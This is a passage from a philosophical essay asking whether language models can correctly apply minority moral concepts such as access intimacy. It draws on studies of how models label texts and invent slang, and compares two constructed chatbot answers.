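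The score, in bits, is 0 if the two sets of labels are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly and half of them are yes. On 449 criteria, Llama-3.3-70B's labels carried about 0.42 bits of information on average, and the recovered rules preserved only about 0.04 bits of it.

To see whether larger models handle such ideas differently, the researchers had 14 open models, with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, label texts by 1,270 criteria from eight fields, including humour, news and peer review. They sorted the criteria by how the scores changed with the models' general ability.

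| Result as models improve | Criteria | What the group leans towards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already transmits | 321 | patterns within a short passage (34%) | a joke's setup and punchline |
| Still improving | 884 | structure across a whole text (28%) | an invented world with coherent rules |
| Reaches a plateau | 65 | identity and social-group awareness (23%) | a parody that captures its target's voice |

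Among the other criteria, only 6 per cent concerned identity or social groups. Spangher and colleagues define this category as criteria that the judge can apply only with knowledge held within a community or by a person. They connect the plateau with Collins's collective tacit knowledge. Misogynoir and access intimacy seem to belong in the same category, so the result is a reason for pessimism about premise 4. Still, more than three quarters of the criteria in the plateau group concerned something else.

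The word "transmits" also overstates the result. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers based the three groups on a different measure, which was how closely each model's labels agreed with those of the other models. They set the standard for success at the level of agreement that strong models reach on rules a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. Models therefore largely agree on the 321 criteria in the top row, but they can agree and still misunderstand the people whose concept it is.

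Each model labelled texts as consistently on the plateau criteria as on the others, but the three most capable models agreed with one another less on the plateau criteria. If the same is true of moral concepts, several chatbots could each have a stable but different concept of access intimacy.

#### How solid the plateau is

The size of the plateau group depends on how the researchers measured general ability. With two other scales built from the same test scores, the group had 12 or 273 criteria instead of 65. When they split the texts in half and analysed each half separately, only 15 of the 65 reached a plateau in both. The group's general character is therefore safer to rely on than whether any one criterion belongs to it.

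The models in the panel are also small by current standards. Spangher and colleagues added a check with the far more capable GPT-5.6, which cleared the bar on none of the 65, but also on only one of 65 comparison criteria. On the rules that a program can check, it was more accurate than the best model in the panel but agreed less with the panel as a whole. Agreement with weaker models is a poor way to score a stronger one, so the check provides little evidence about whether the newest systems grasp these ideas.

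People seem to do better on some of these criteria. The researchers found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and agreement was moderate or high for 28 of those (76 per cent), which suggests that the criteria are not simply vague. But the comparison is loose, because the high figures come mostly from trained coders who followed a written guide, and because the studies don't always closely match the criteria. For a criterion about comedians drawing on their own lives, the closest study asked whether forum posts disclosed the writer's medical condition. Human agreement was poor on 53 per cent of the 679 other criteria that had studies.

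#### What didn't help, and what did

Spangher and colleagues added four labelled examples to the definitions of 449 criteria, which helped little. On the two models where examples helped most clearly, the average gain was 0.006 bits. About 43 criteria improved clearly on each model, but only four improved on both, about as many as chance would produce. The main text describes all 449 as plateau criteria, but the appendix shows that only 65 were, while 152 already transmit and 232 are still improving. The plateau criteria gained no more than the rest. In a separate test, showing the second model 90 labelled texts instead of 30 did not help either.

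Better texts helped more than extra labels. The researchers had first tested the humour criteria on short Reddit jokes, which can't show a comic persona that develops over several pages. When they switched to published humour pieces of 250 to 1,500 words, the plateau criteria gained 0.066 bits on one model and a similar amount on a larger one, while comparison criteria stayed about the same on the first model. Much of the humour plateau may therefore have arisen because the texts didn't contain what the criteria described. A moral test could easily have the same flaw, because a two-line story about lunch may not contain enough for a person or a model to recognise access intimacy.

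The researchers raise another explanation, close to McDowell's argument, but did not test it. Whether a satirical piece hits the right target may depend on the judge's standpoint, and the instructions never specified one. A model told to judge as a disabled reader who knows Mingus's work might do better than one told only the definition.

The results also differ from those for facts, where accuracy rises with the number of relevant documents. The researchers counted how often the words in each criterion's name occur in the open corpus Dolma, and found almost no correlation (0.03) with how capable a model had to be before it acquired the criterion. This is encouraging for rare concepts, but the evidence is weak. The count for a name such as "active voice" mostly reflects how common the two words are, and the models may not have been trained on Dolma.

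None of the 1,270 criteria is a moral concept in the sense that matters here. A version of the experiment for moral concepts would replace the panel of models with people. Disabled readers who use the term could sort a hundred full-length accounts of friendship, including near misses such as the care worker with the form. If a model agreed with the readers about as often as they agreed with one another, it would have passed a reasonable test of whether it can apply the concept.

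### A cheerful imitation

A model may also reproduce the general manner of a community's language but change its mood. Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, compared entries from the Online Slang Dictionary with 58,197 slang uses invented by GPT-4o and a small Llama 3 model. The invented terms were plausible, and GPT-4o used slightly more parts per word than people do, about 2.4 to 2.6 compared with 2.0.

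The larger difference was in subject matter. The most prominent words in the human definitions were about sex, money and people, and many were swear words. Those in GPT-4o's definitions included "energy", "enthusiasm", "laughter" and "smile". Wu and Sun suggest that post-training may steer models away from offensive content and towards positive content. They conclude that the models picked up the inventiveness of slang but not the culture it reflects.

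The comparison has limits, since contributors to a slang dictionary may favor rude words, and inventing slang is a different task from explaining an existing term. But a similar bias would be especially harmful to minority moral concepts, many of which began as complaints. Mingus writes about both closeness and the exhaustion that makes it precious. An account of access intimacy that kept the warmth but left out the exhaustion would hide why disabled people needed the term.

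Kay and colleagues call failures of this kind generative hermeneutical ignorance, in which a generative system "lacks the interpretive frameworks to understand human experiences" and so misrepresents them. They draw on Medina's distinction between a group that goes unrecognised and a group that others see but misunderstand. A chatbot that never mentions access intimacy leaves disabled people's idea unrecognised, while one that gets it badly wrong gives the user a false version of it. The second failure can be harder to notice, because the user thinks she has heard of the idea.

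Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, argues that language models present themselves as having a view from nowhere, treat non-Western ways of knowing as inferior, and gradually erode what is distinctive about them. He calls this generative hermeneutical erasure. It is a slower harm than ignorance in Kay and colleagues' sense, which can occur in a single answer. Mollema is concerned with how years of such answers affect a community's ability to make sense of the world.

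His argument is philosophical, and showing that erasure is happening would require evidence that people's usage is changing. One could check, for example, whether young Yoruba speakers who use chatbots are more likely than their parents to describe an omoluabi with a general list of virtues. Erasure could plausibly happen because people publish what chatbots tell them and crawlers collect it, so the flattened version of a concept takes up more of the next corpus. That version can outnumber two hundred good pages much more easily than two million.

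### Two answers about access intimacy

The two answers below are constructed for this comparison, and no model produced them. Both respond to the woman who asks whether there is a word for how close she feels to the colleague who checks for steps. The first is usable:

> The term "access intimacy" may fit. Mia Mingus, a disability justice writer, used it in a 2011 blog post for the ease you feel with someone who understands your access needs. It doesn't have to be romantic, though it always takes years to develop. It might explain why you feel closer to him than to friends who leave all the checking to you. Reading her post, "Access Intimacy", is the best way to find out whether this is what you mean.

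The second flattens the concept into accessibility:

> This is called access intimacy, which means making sure that disabled people can use the same places as everyone else and feel included there. Your colleague is clearly thoughtful about accessibility. You could thank him and ask your manager to make access checks a standard part of planning team lunches.

Both answers contain the right term and are worded with equal confidence. The usable answer also contains a mistake, because Mingus says the feeling can arise in a moment with a stranger. Applying each answer to new cases shows how much of it is correct.

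| New case | By the usable answer | By the flattened answer | By Mingus's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger on a train sees what she needs and does it without fuss | No, it is too soon | Yes, he made the train accessible | It can be |
| The colleague plans carefully, the lift breaks, and they go home | Yes, he understood her needs | No, she couldn't get in | It can be |
| A friend picks a venue with a ramp and leaves her to check everything else | No, she did the work alone | Yes, the venue is accessible | Probably not |

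The usable answer is wrong on one of the three cases, and the flattened answer is wrong on two. The flattened answer is right about the stranger, but for a reason unrelated to closeness, because it uses a concept about buildings in place of one about a relationship.

The answers also differ in what they lead her to do. On Rachel Fraser's account, the conclusions people draw from a concept are part of the concept. The usable answer might lead the woman to value the friendship more, or to tell her other friends how much checking she does. The flattened answer sends her to her manager. This sensible advice could make the lunches easier for everyone, but it responds to her question about a feeling as if she had asked for better facilities.

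Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that anyone who makes a charge of erasure should first specify six things. For the second answer, the target is access intimacy as disabled writers describe it, and the object of analysis is the chatbot's answer. The base knowledge, which the answer ought to reflect, includes Mingus's post. The background conditions are a long habit of treating disabled people's lives as a matter of ramps and regulations. The alternative is the usable answer, and the de-emphasis is that the explanation leaves out closeness. With these specified, I think it is fair to call the second answer erasure.

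A developer might reply that the model had never seen Mingus's post. Liu and colleagues judge a system by what people may reasonably expect it to draw on, which can go beyond its training data. Their example is a general-purpose system trained only on English, which users may still expect to know about traditions described in other languages. By that standard, the gap in the corpus would not excuse the model's answer, even though it would explain it.

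### Second-hand concepts and rough pointers

The optimists can object that this standard is too high, since hardly anyone could pass a strict test on most of the moral concepts they use. People talk about karma without having read any Hindu or Buddhist philosophy, and Putnam and Burge argued that speakers can use words whose meaning others understand better. If a friend half remembered Mingus's post and passed the idea on, nobody would object that the friend lacked collective tacit knowledge.

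This is a good reply to McDowell and Collins, whose arguments concern full command of a concept, but a weaker defence of the flattened answer. A friend who half remembers something usually says so, and the woman can ask where it came from. The chatbot's answer gives no sign that anything is missing, and the same mistake may reach thousands of people.

A stronger reply is that the model only has to point the woman to Mingus's post, which would correct the mistake about years. The post could also lead her to other disabled writers, and perhaps to a group where people use the term and would tell her if she misapplied it. The community would then teach her what the model can't, so the gist from the model would be enough.

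The flattened answer is a test of how rough the gist can be. It includes the term "access intimacy", and a web search for it would lead the woman to Mingus. But she has little reason to search, because she gathers from the answer that the term is about accessibility, which she already knows about as a wheelchair user. A pointer can be wrong about dates, details and even some of the cases, but the person it is meant for won't follow it unless it conveys roughly why people care about the concept. That evaluative point is therefore the most important part for a model to preserve, and it could easily be lost in an answer that is pleasant and slightly inaccurate.

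Pointing to a source also works only if somebody reads it. Designers choosing values for an AI system have time to do so. But if a company used a model to sort thousands of workplace complaints and flag cases of misogynoir, nobody would read Moya Bailey's book before the model labelled each complaint. The model would have to apply the concept correctly by itself, to cases that no text describes.
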